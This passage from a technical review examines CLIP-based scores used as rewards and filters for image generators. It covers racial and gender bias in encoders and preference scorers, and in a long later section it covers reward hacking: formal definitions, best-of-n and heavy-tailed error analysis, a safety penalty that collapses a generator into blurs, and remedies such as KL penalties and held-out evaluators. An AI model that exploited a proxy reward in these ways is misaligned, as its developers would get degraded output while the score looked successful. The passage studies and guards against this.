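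The share of portraits labelled "human being" fell from 18.6 percent with the smaller training set to 9.4 percent with the larger one. The share of Black women labelled "criminal" rose from 21.2 to 41.3 percent. For Black men, the average probability of that label rose from 0.22 to 0.65.

These figures look dramatic partly because CLIP magnifies small differences in similarity when it converts them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1/100, the probability of "criminal" rises from 0.22 to 0.65 if a picture's similarity to that label increases by about 0.02 relative to the other labels. This change is small, but it is as large as the gap that multiplied the filter's errors by seven. A portrait contains no evidence of a crime, so any consistent difference between groups is a failure of invariance.

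Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 14 models in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* and found that the effect of more data depends on the encoder's size. Moving from 400 million to 2 billion training pairs increased the probability of the label "criminal" by 65 percent for Black men and 69 percent for Latino men in the larger encoders, but reduced it by 20 and 47 percent in the smaller ones.

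Later studies mostly attribute these biases to the training data. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP with 374 words covering ten types of bias and traced examples of the stereotypes it found to a large dataset used to train such models. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) studied 43 CLIP models and found that those trained on more data reproduced subtler human prejudices about faces. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that training open-source CLIP models on the larger LAION dataset doubled one measure of gender skew and increased race skew.

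Developers therefore can't assume that a newer encoder is free of this bias because it was trained on more web data. Results also differ enough between small and large encoders that developers can learn little about one model from an audit of another.

### Detectors of unsafe images

Older nudity filters had a more obvious problem with skin colour because they counted skin-like pixels and flagged a picture if the share was too high. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) lists sensitivity to skin colour and lighting among the limitations of this method. Embedding-based scores do not need an explicit colour rule, but they can fail in other ways.

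The creators of LAION-400M used CLIP to mark each image as "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" or "NSFW" ("not safe for work"), and reported that less than 1 percent of the collection was unsafe. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) describes repeatedly finding unsafe images with searches for words like "Desi", "Latina" and "nun", and concludes that the CLIP-based mark was unreliable as a filter. The web may contain more sexual images with those captions, which is a difference in harm, and CLIP may also have failed to mark them, which is a measurement error.

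Audits of image generators also have trouble separating bias in the generator from bias in the detector. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) applied an unsafe-image detector to generated pictures of women and men of different races. The researchers had already noticed how often the women's skin was exposed. If a detector flags more of the women, the generator may have drawn them with fewer clothes, or the detector may flag women more readily than equally dressed men. Measuring how much each contributes requires independent labels for the same pictures.

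### Drift towards white subjects

Most recent audits concern preference scorers, models trained to predict which generated picture people will like better. Developers use them as rewards to improve image quality. One such scorer is HPSv2, which is fine-tuned from CLIP and supplies the embeddings for SafeDiffusion-R1. PickScore is also fine-tuned from CLIP, while ImageReward is built on a different image-text model.

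Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens to the people in a picture when a program tries to raise such a score. The test leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which it starts:

$$\varepsilon^*=\arg\max_\varepsilon R(G(\varepsilon,p),p)$$

G is the generator, ε the starting noise, p the prompt and R the score. An extra term keeps the noise close to the kind the generator was trained on.

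The researchers first needed pictures of people from different groups, all generated from the same neutral prompt. For 15 occupations, they generated reference pictures with detailed prompts such as "photo of an Asian female doctor", then searched for noise that would produce a similar person from "photo of a doctor". Starting from that noise, the program made 100 adjustments to raise the score. If the score measured only quality, the doctor's apparent race should not have tended to change in one direction.

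Among people who did not look white at the start, 89.2 percent looked white at the end with HPSv2, 76.1 percent with ImageReward and 36.2 percent with plain CLIP. People who looked white at the start nearly always stayed that way. Among people who looked like women at the start, more than 39 percent looked like men at the end with ImageReward, and more than 26 percent did with CLIP.

One possible explanation is that the generators already tend to draw white doctors, and any disturbance of the carefully chosen noise brings that default back. Abdel Magid and colleagues also ran the procedure in reverse, to lower the score, which helps test this explanation. The people then mostly kept their apparent race, and with HPSv2 and ImageReward some who had not looked Black came to look Black. So the direction of the change depends on the score and not only on the generator.

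The exact percentages are less certain. The researchers classified apparent race by embedding each picture with CLIP and finding the nearest group average among the Chicago Face Database portraits. HPSv2 is a fine-tuned CLIP, so optimisation could exploit features that both encoders associate with white faces but that a person would not see. The example pictures show visible changes, but human ratings would give a better estimate of how common they are. The procedure also weighted the scores differently, at 5.0 for HPSv2 and 0.01 for CLIP. Because the scores have different scales, CLIP's lower percentage could partly reflect weaker optimisation.

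A second experiment used prompts that named the person's gender and sometimes race, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". Raising PickScore increased the share of pictures that an unsafe-image classifier flagged by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The classifier might be biased, but a separate measurement of exposed skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women. If a developer added PickScore to a safety reward to preserve image quality, the two rewards could therefore conflict, especially in pictures of women.

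### Scores for matched pictures

Abdel Magid and colleagues then scored sets of generated pictures that differed mainly in the person's race and gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward generally ranked white subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even when the text was unflattering, such as "dishonest". Plain CLIP's scores differed less between groups, and it usually ranked Black subjects last.

On average, 27 of the 30 descriptions with the largest gender gap in scores named an occupation. The gaps tended to follow US employment statistics, with male faces scoring higher for mostly male jobs and female faces for mostly female ones. The scores therefore partly reflect how typical a picture is, so a good picture of a female firefighter could score lower because most firefighters are men.

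VQAScore uses a vision-language model to estimate whether a picture matches a text. It ranked white subjects above Black subjects for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones, a pattern that would be worse in a harm score.

These two patterns affect a prompt margin differently. If group A scores 0.02 higher than group B on both safe and unsafe captions, the advantage cancels. If group A scores 0.02 higher on safe captions and 0.02 lower on unsafe ones, the margins differ by 0.04. HPSv2's preference for white subjects may therefore largely disappear from a margin, while the gap from a pattern like VQAScore's would double. The published rankings don't give the size of each difference, so the cancellation may be incomplete.

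### From scorer to trained model

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced gender bias from the scorer into a trained video generator. They generated pictures of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, such as baking or driving, with 100 pictures for each combination. They scored each picture against a gender-neutral text, then subtracted the women's average score from the men's and expressed the difference in standard deviations.

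Plain CLIP was nearly neutral, at −0.07. HPSv2.0 clearly favoured men, at +0.60. HPSv2.1, a later version trained on different data, slightly favoured women (−0.10), as did PickScore (−0.12). The researchers then trained the same video generator with each of the three preference scorers. They also trained two new scorers on 2.94 million pairs of pictures, labelling the man as the winner in every pair for one scorer and the woman for the other.

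| Scorer used in training | Scorer's preference | Men in the generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The best evidence that a scorer's preference causes the change comes from the two purpose-built scorers, because they favored different genders. Three vision-language models classified the gender of the people in the videos, and their labels agreed well with human judgements.

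However, the strength of a scorer's preference was a poor predictor of how much training with it changed the share of men. HPSv2.1's preference for women was about a seventh as strong as that of the scorer built to favor them, yet training with it reduced the share of men slightly more. A score can therefore look almost neutral on a fixed set of pictures and still strongly affect who appears after training.

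### Attractive faces

HPSv2.1's large effect may arise because the scorer rewards something that often accompanies gender. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) argues that for faces this is attractiveness.

They first studied how people make the kind of choices that train the scorers. Forty-seven participants ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, which should be equally realistic, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. This happened even when participants were told to judge image quality, but the effect was stronger when they were told to rank by aesthetic preference.

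Mannering and colleagues used an editing model to change one of 40 attributes at a time, such as age, hair colour or make-up, in 100 celebrity portraits. They scored the 16,000 resulting images against the text "a photo of a face".

| Scorer | Attribute with the strongest correlation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
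| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes | −0.39 |
| Plain CLIP | Heavy make-up | −0.33 |

Attractiveness ranked first for four of the five preference scorers but not for plain CLIP. Since several of the scorers are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, this suggests that their preference for attractiveness came from human choices. Plain CLIP's score still fell with lipstick and heavy make-up and rose with bushy eyebrows and the attribute "male". A harm score built on plain CLIP might therefore avoid the preference for attractiveness but still respond to signs of gender.

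The editing model could have drawn attractive faces more skilfully than unattractive ones, making the pictures of attractive faces better. Mannering and colleagues therefore also tested unedited photographs, using HPSv3 because its training data included real images. HPSv3's scores still correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two collections.

Fine-tuning image generators with HPSv2.1 or PickScore strengthened the effect, making the generated faces more attractive, younger and more often female. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that the same two scorers increased the share of women in videos, although neither study tests whether attractiveness explains the shift toward women.

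The preference could even outweigh the prompt. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", one generator produced faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adjusting the noise to increase the HPSv2.1 score raised that average to 0.87. The images therefore matched the prompt less well, even though HPSv2.1 is supposed to measure that match.

### Edits to skin lightness

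Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, questions whether scorers' apparent preferences for a skin tone are about skin at all. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in small steps and left the rest of each picture unchanged. The experiment tested four scorers on 210 photographs of real faces and 54 generated ones, with seven versions of each.

The LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which developers use to filter training images, gave higher scores to darker versions of generated faces. Choosing the highest-scoring of four pictures darkened the average skin tone by about one step on a common six-step scale. For real faces, the original photograph scored near the top, and both lighter and darker versions scored lower. Choosing the best of four had almost no effect on skin tone for these faces.

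As a control, Xu changed the lightness of everything except the skin. LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore scores fell about as much as they had for the skin edits. These two scorers therefore seem to penalize altering a photograph of a real face, whichever part is changed. Xu calls this a fidelity preference. ImageReward and HPSv2 didn't show it consistently.

The control is convincing for real photographs, but it doesn't explain the result on generated faces. Xu attributes that result to differences in lighting and composition between generated images of people with different skin tones. But the tests on generated faces also compared edited versions of a single picture, so the composition was the same. The generated faces may have been too brightly lit, so that darkening improved them, but the experiment doesn't test this.

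Results on generated faces are also more relevant to a training reward, because the reward is applied to generated pictures. A preference that disappears on real photographs can still change what the generator learns to produce. Results on real faces matter more for a filter that sorts photographs from the web.

### One scorer in four designs

HPSv2 appears in all four of these audits, and the results seem to conflict.

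| Study | What changes between pictures | Result for HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Abdel Magid and colleagues | Apparent race and gender, in matched generated pictures | White subjects generally rank highest |
| Cai and colleagues | Ethnicity named in the prompt that produced the picture | White subjects score below average |
| Mannering and colleagues | One facial attribute, edited | Attractiveness has the strongest correlation |
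| Xu | Skin lightness alone, edited in real photographs | Scores hardly change |

Xu's result doesn't contradict the first one, as Xu points out, because perceived race also involves hair and facial features. Editing only the lightness shows clearly whether lightness alone changes the score, but that is a narrow question. Comparing matched pictures of different people addresses the question that matters more for fairness, but the pictures also differ in small ways, such as earrings, facial hair or background, any of which could affect the score.

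The disagreement between Abdel Magid and colleagues and Cai and colleagues is harder to resolve. Both compared generated people of different groups, but they used different image generators and different texts. If one generator draws white subjects less attractively than another, the scorer's apparent racial preference could differ between them. The audits also cover more than one version of HPSv2, and the change from version 2.0 to 2.1 reversed the gender preference. A developer should therefore audit the exact version of the scorer they plan to use, on pictures from the generator they will train with it.

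### How far the findings apply to harm scores

Preference scorers such as HPSv2 predict how much people will like a picture, so a lower score for a picture of a Black doctor doesn't show that a safety score would rate it as more harmful. The tests of professionals and crime labels are closer to harm scores, but they used older CLIP models and captions that no safety reward uses.

SafeDiffusion-R1 is an exception, because its safety reward contains a preference score. The prompt-matching term is the same similarity that HPSv2 uses to predict preferences, and it has more weight than the safety term even for unsafe prompts. A preference for white or attractive faces could therefore affect training directly, even if it cancelled out of the safety term.

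It is unknown whether training by Kumar and colleagues shifted the apparent gender and race of the people their generator depicts. They retrained the generator with a penalty on large changes, while Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the noise for one picture at a time, so any drift could be much smaller. Counting the apparent gender and race of people in pictures from neutral prompts, before and after training, would reveal a drift that tests of nudity and object composition would not detect.

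Mannering and colleagues correct a biased score by adding a multiple of the face's predicted attractiveness, chosen so that the corrected score carries as little information as possible about attractiveness. For one generator's pictures, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09 and changed the scores only slightly.

The same correction could damage a harm score if developers applied it to demographic groups without regard to harm. On the website where 30 percent of group B's pictures and 10 percent of group A's are nude, the original score already gives equally harmful pictures the same score in both groups. To remove the gap in averages, developers would have to subtract 0.02 from the score of every picture of group B. Its nude pictures would then score 0.28 while group A's still scored 0.30, and a filter with a threshold of 0.29 would block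 all of group A's nude pictures and none of group B's. Developers can avoid this by estimating the correction from pictures that people have judged equally harmful.

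## Reward hacking: validity under optimisation

A developer can check a score's coverage, agreement and fairness on a fixed set of pictures, but training changes the pictures being scored. The generator learns to make whatever scores well, including kinds of pictures that appeared in neither the encoder's training data nor the developer's tests. The score can fail on these even if it ranks ordinary pictures correctly.

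*FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in an attempt to add sunglasses to a picture. Adjusting the picture to raise its CLIP similarity to the request increased the similarity from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. A different editing signal produced clearly visible sunglasses with a similarity of only 0.271, well below the score of the failed edit.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

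He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a formal definition of reward hacking. Let R be the true reward, R̃ the proxy that training uses, and J(π, R) the average true reward that a policy π earns. For an image generator, the policy is the generator itself. The proxy is hackable relative to the original generator, π_ref, if

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)\quad\text{for some }\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\tilde R)$$

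Under this definition, a reward is hackable if at least one generator with the highest possible proxy score is worse than the original by the true measure. Real training seldom reaches that maximum, so a developer who stops early can still benefit from a hackable reward. The definition also depends on a true reward that nobody can compute, so researchers who choose different substitutes for it can disagree about whether hacking has occurred.

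*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines a related idea, overoptimisation, as a stage of training in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. Suppose that the proxy reward rises throughout training, but people rate the generator's pictures at 50 points before training, 70 halfway through and 60 at the end. The second half of training is overoptimisation, although the final generator is still better than the original.

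The classic measurements of reward hacking come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and optimised against weaker proxy models trained to imitate it. The gold-standard score rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. This happened both when they used reinforcement learning and when they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score.

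### The best of 1,000 pictures

Keeping the highest-scoring picture is the easiest kind of optimisation to analyse. Suppose that a picture's score U is its true safety V plus an error X. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Safety and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, which gives

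$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{u}{2}$$

The chosen picture therefore has a true safety of only about 2.3, and the rest of its score is luck. Selecting with a perfect score would have given a picture with a true safety of 3.24. With a million pictures, the best score rises to about 6.9 and the chosen picture's true safety to about 3.4. Selecting from more pictures widens the gap between score and true safety, but still yields a safer picture.

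That changes if extreme errors are common. Suppose the error follows a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but produces huge values far more often. The best of 1,000 scores then exceeds 460 about half the time. Error accounts for nearly all of a score that high, so a picture with a score of 460 has an expected true safety of roughly 2/460, or 0.004, and selecting it gains almost nothing.

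Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, meaning that its extreme values are much more common, the average true value of the selected items falls back to the average for all items as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected items keeps growing.

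A cosine can't exceed 1, so a similarity reward can't have errors of unlimited size, and Kwa and colleagues name bounded rewards as one way to prevent the catastrophic case. But a bounded or light-tailed error can still do damage if it depends on the true value. In one of their examples, the score is exact except for middling pictures, with a true safety between −1 and 1, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all very high scores then belong to middling pictures with lucky errors. However strict the selection, the average true safety approaches 1 and stops there. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but a high score favours the upper end of the middling range.)

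True safety or quality can fall if the features that fool a score also make a picture worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains the decline Gao and colleagues measured, because the language reward models Kwa's group tested mostly showed light tails. Such dependence is also the more realistic worry for CLIP, because its mistakes depend on what a picture contains.

### Faults that appear in training

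Most experiments with image generators train the generator on one scorer and measure how its scores on others change. Only some of these scorers are CLIP-style, and an object detector's failure is weak evidence about CLIP.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards in separate runs. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 to write legible text in pictures. The rewards led to different faults:

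| Reward | Type of scorer | Typical faults | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Fine-tuned CLIP | Over-saturated colours, showy backgrounds, objects in the wrong place | Hong and colleagues |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector | Simple scenes built around one object, little variety | Hong and colleagues |
| ORM | Language model that takes images as input | Much the same as with the object detector | Hong and colleagues |
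| Text accuracy | Program that reads the text | Noise, blurred backgrounds | He and colleagues |

Optimising for any of the rewards that Hong and colleagues tried also produced structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one faulty and one sound image for the same prompt. HPS scored the sound image higher in 108 pairs, which is about chance. An aesthetic predictor that uses CLIP features did so in only 84, so it tended to prefer the faulty image. ImageReward did better, with 133 correct and 7 ties. A generator trained on HPS therefore receives little or no penalty for such errors.

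Training on HPS still improved the model's scores on WISE, a benchmark that grades generated pictures. Consistency with the prompt rose from 0.24 to 0.30, realism from 0.36 to 0.45 and aesthetics from 0.38 to 0.61. If we use WISE as a stand-in for the true reward, the HPS-trained model isn't an example of reward hacking in the formal sense, even though its pictures have garish colours and extra limbs.

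Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested plain CLIP directly in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. They trained a generator on CLIP similarity alone and recorded how four scores changed.

| Score | Measures | After 200 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the reward) | Match with the prompt | +3.40% | +7.27% |
| ICT | Match with the prompt | +0.26% | +6.16% |
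| HPS | Human preference | −0.08% | −2.78% |
| HP | Human preference | −0.05% | −4.38% |

The rise in ICT suggests that the pictures really did match their prompts better. Nearly all of the drop in the preference scores came after the first 200 steps. HPS fell even though it is a fine-tuned CLIP model, so a related scorer can sometimes reveal a problem.

Reward hacking depends on the training method as well as the reward. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with four existing methods and scored the results with a later version of HPS and two outside scorers. On one set of prompts, training with AlignProp raised the HPS score from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. Training with ReFL raised the HPS score to 34.95 and also raised PickScore, to 21.96. A high reward from a CLIP-style scorer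 is therefore not in itself a sign of hacking.

Most of the damage in these studies is to style and structure. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting as known effects of training on PickScore or HPS, and Abdel Magid and colleagues found that raising HPSv2 scores also changed people's apparent race. None of these scorers measures harm, but SafeDiffusion-R1 relies on HPSv2 and could have some of the same weaknesses.

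### Small differences in a group

SafeDiffusion-R1 and many similar methods take the difference between each picture's reward and its group's average, then divide it by the spread of the group's rewards. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out that CLIP and HPS each give very similar scores to pictures made for the same prompt, so this division can turn a trivial difference into a strong training signal.

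Suppose a picture's reward is 0.001 above its group's average. If the group's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02, the picture's advantage is 0.001/0.02 = 0.05, and the picture has little influence. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the advantage is 1. So once safety training has removed most of the nudity, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences that remain, such as the lighting.

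He et al. also trained without the division. In their text-writing task, text accuracy fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, and the score from HPSv3, which they did not use in training, rose from 8.11 to 8.32. The untrained generator had scored 9.70, so most of the drop remained.

### Why an empty picture avoids an unsafe caption

Kumar and colleagues compared several rewards before settling on the steering reward of SafeDiffusion-R1. The simplest was a pure penalty, equal to a picture's CLIP similarity to an unsafe prompt multiplied by −1. The table gives the average unsafe score on nudity prompts from NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts. It also gives FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a reference set (lower is closer), and CLIP-T, which measures how well pictures match their prompts.

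| Reward | Unsafe score | FID | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.99 | 90.91 | 27.07 |
| Penalty only | 0.018 | 167.49 | 23.31 |
| Match harmless prompts, avoid unsafe ones | 0.246 | 99.59 | 28.76 |
| The same, with an extra penalty from LLaVA | 0.151 | 103.40 | 28.44 |
| Steering reward | 0.002 | 98.52 | 28.74 |

The penalty removed almost all nudity, but the generator collapsed. It produced blurred pictures with strange colours and no recognisable structure for both harmless and unsafe prompts.

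The reason is that "unlike this caption" describes no particular picture. A photograph of a teapot and a grey blur are both unlike a caption about a nude person on a beach. A picture of a clothed person on a beach, which the developer presumably wants, scores worse than either because it still shares a person and a beach with the caption. The invented numbers below compare the penalty with the part of the steering reward that decides the ranking, which is the similarity to the prompt plus half the picture's position along the safety direction.

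| Picture | Similarity to the unsafe prompt | Penalty-only reward | Position along the safety direction | Steering reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude person on a beach | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Clothed person on a beach | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Empty beach | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Structureless blur | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The penalty ranks the blur first. The steering reward ranks the clothed person first and the blur last, because it still increases with similarity to the prompt.

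The two runs also used different prompts. The penalty-only run had about 1,500 unsafe prompts and no harmless ones, while the steering run had about 7,000 harmless prompts, which could help preserve image quality. But Kumar and colleagues trained another generator with the steering reward on nudity prompts alone, and its accuracy at composing objects was 44.1 percent, slightly above the original generator's 42.1 percent. The lack of harmless prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the collapse by itself.

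Whether the collapse counts as reward hacking depends on the true objective. If the objective is to avoid nudity, the penalty worked, since a blur contains none and NudeNet correctly passed it. If the objective is to produce safe pictures that someone could use, the collapse is reward hacking, because the reward rose while the pictures became less usable, and a developer who measured only safety would have judged the generator a success.

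Image generation can also get worse when the reward does describe something to aim for. Composition accuracy dropped to 10.8 percent in the run with ChatGPT's anchors, even though the training data still included the harmless composition prompts. This run differed from the more successful ones only in its anchors, so the anchors must be responsible. If the program also steered harmless prompts, the reward for a request for two apples beside a cup would have depended more on whether the picture was generally pleasant and less on whether it showed the right number of apples.

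### Penalties for drifting from the original generator

The most common remedy is a penalty on changes to the generator. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how much the trained generator's choices differ from the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For any two pictures A and B, the ideal solution satisfies

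$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde R(A)-\tilde R(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose A and B were equally likely at first and the proxy wrongly gives A a reward 0.02 higher. With β at 0.01, A becomes 7.4 times as likely as B. With β at 0.04, it becomes only 1.6 times as likely. Raising β would weaken a correct preference by the same amount, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether the preference is correct.

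He and colleagues measured this trade-off by training on GenEval, a test of composing objects that relies on an object detector.

| Generator | GenEval (the reward) | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 28.2 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 28.5 | 22.06 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on all pictures | 0.81 | 28.7 | 22.50 | 10.17 |
| Penalty on suspicious pictures | 0.95 | 29.4 | 22.34 | 9.27 |

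The ordinary penalty protected quality but substantially reduced the gain, and it may only postpone the damage. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that runs with and without a penalty show similar hacking once they reach similar rewards. A second experiment by He and colleagues, which used a different training algorithm, is consistent with this finding. Between steps 400 and 1,200 of a run with a penalty, the GenEval reward rose from 0.72 to 0.90 while HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04.

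The last row of the table shows He and colleagues' own method, which applies the penalty only to the roughly 10 percent of pictures that do much better on the reward than on two other scorers. For example, a picture that beats 95 percent of its batch on the reward but only 20 and 30 percent on the others gets a suspicion value of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The method also periodically replaces the reference generator with the current one, so the penalty doesn't hold back later progress.

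An ordinary penalty can't detect an invalid score, but comparing scorers can at least flag individual pictures. The comparison doesn't prevent all the damage, since HPSv3 and PickScore ended slightly below their original values. For a safety reward, the comparison scorers would have to measure harm, but He and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, which aren't designed to penalise an attractive picture for showing someone being bullied.

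### Flatter reward surfaces

Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which a change too small for people to notice makes a classifier give the wrong answer. They suspect that a generator finds narrow peaks where the score is high only for a very specific arrangement of pixels. They therefore replace a picture's reward with the lowest reward among its close neighbours:

$$\tilde r(\mathbf{x})=\min_{\|\boldsymbol\delta\|<\rho} r(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol\delta)$$

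Here **x** is the picture, **δ** is a small change to its pixels, and ρ is the largest change allowed. Suppose one picture scores 0.30 but drops to 0.18 after a tiny change, while another scores 0.27 and never drops below 0.26. The new reward is higher for the second. In practice, the program changes the pixels in a single step, in the direction that lowers the reward fastest, and makes a similar small change to the generator's weights.

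With this change, AlignProp's HPS score rose from 24.93 to 32.02 and its PickScore from 20.21 to 21.53, so the method improved an outside measure along with the reward. This is better evidence than Kim and Sim's other result, a correlation of −0.80 between the steepness of the reward and PickScore during training, because many other things change over that period and steepness may not have caused the decline. Most of the outside measures are other scoring models, and the human study had only 17 participants.

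Flattening removes errors that depend on fine detail, but it would do little about an error that covers a large region, such as a preference for bright colours, because all the neighbours of a bright picture are bright too. Likewise, if a safety score rates pictures as safe because their style is wholesome, flattening would not correct it. The method makes one kind of exploitation harder, but it doesn't show whether the score is valid.

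### Several rewards at once

Two scorers are harder for a generator to exploit than one if they make different errors. In the example with 1,000 pictures, averaging two scores with independent errors raises the chosen picture's true safety from about 2.3 to 2.6. If both scores make the same errors, the average is no better than either score alone.

Hong and colleagues combined HPS with the object detector. This made training more stable, but the pictures were still over-saturated and still had structural errors, since neither scorer reliably penalised them. They then built a third reward to detect structural errors, using about 200 example pictures to refine the instructions given to a vision-language model. This reward scored the structurally sound picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the realism score on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from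 0.61 to 0.55.

In the safety experiments, the extra reward deducted 5 points whenever the vision-language model LLaVA classified a picture as matching an unsafe description. This lowered the unsafe score from 0.246 to 0.151, but the FID rose slightly and some pictures became distorted.

Ba and colleagues add that the scorers should not all be treated equally. Plain CLIP picked the picture people preferred in only 60 percent of pairs, compared with 73 percent for HPS and 88 percent for the best scorer they tested. They expect the less accurate scorers to be easier to exploit, so their method uses a vision-language model to look for early signs of collapse. When it finds them, training drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator.

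Disagreement between rewards during training can reveal a problem, but agreement is less informative because training pushes all the rewards up together, and the generator may be exploiting a weakness they share.

### Evaluators kept out of training

Developers can check whether the reward still tracks the objective by using a measure that plays no part in training. They plot both during training and look for the point where the outside measure starts to fall while the reward keeps rising. In driving, removing the CLIP bonus from the evaluation was enough to show Tetteh and Fleming that their agents had made almost no progress on the racetrack.

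In the GenEval run without a penalty, CLIPScore rose slightly, from 28.2 to 28.5, while HPSv3 dropped from 9.70 to 6.91. A developer who relied on CLIPScore would have missed that drop. Supporting a claim about harm also requires an evaluator that measures harm, which FID and composition accuracy do not.

The average score can rise even when some pictures become much worse, for example if 90 of 100 pictures improve a little and the other 10 collapse. Ba and colleagues therefore measure the share of pictures that get worse on every scorer, which they call the joint collapse rate. In this example, it could be as high as 10 percent.

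An evaluator loses some of its independence whenever a developer uses it to make decisions. Kumar and colleagues chose their steering strength by its effect on the nudity rate in validation tests. This is reasonable, but it gives the final nudity results an advantage, though probably a small one, since it was a single choice. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn of a larger version of the problem, in which models and evaluators adapt to each other over many rounds and end up with the same blind spots.

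### The steering reward as a counterexample

One could argue that SafeDiffusion-R1 has already passed this test, because its full training run removed nearly all nudity and left the pictures recognisable. Kumar and colleagues also report that the share of inappropriate pictures fell steadily during training in all seven categories of the I2P benchmark, with no sign of the upturn that overoptimisation would cause.

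The prompt-matching term probably prevents the collapse, judging by the comparison with the penalty-only reward. The variant without safe anchors kept that term, and its pictures also stayed intact.

However, the training put limited pressure on the reward. It changed about 2.4 million parameters, less than 0.3 percent of the generator's total, and used very small updates and a penalty for drift. The KL divergence stayed below 0.05. The reward remained valid while the generator stayed close to the original, but a developer who trains longer, updates more parameters or weakens the penalty would have to test it again. The generator still drifted somewhat, and its FID on prompts for everyday scenes rose from 37.35 to 52.28. Kumar and colleagues attribute this rise to training on generated pictures, which differ from the real photographs in the reference set.

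Avoiding collapse also preserves picture quality, but a sharp, well-composed picture can still be harmful. The results for harms other than nudity depend on Q16, which is itself built on CLIP. As measured by Q16, the share of inappropriate pictures fell by 81 percent for sexual prompts and 75 percent for shocking ones, but by only 33 percent for harassment and 35 percent for illegal activity, which the compact anchors don't mention.

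A stronger test would continue the training well beyond the published run, with a weaker drift penalty, and save the generator at regular intervals. People who don't know the rewards would separately rate the nudity, violence and harassment in pictures from each saved version. If the reward kept rising while the ratings for harassment stayed flat or got worse, the score would have failed as a measure of harm in general, even if every picture was sharp and free of nudity.
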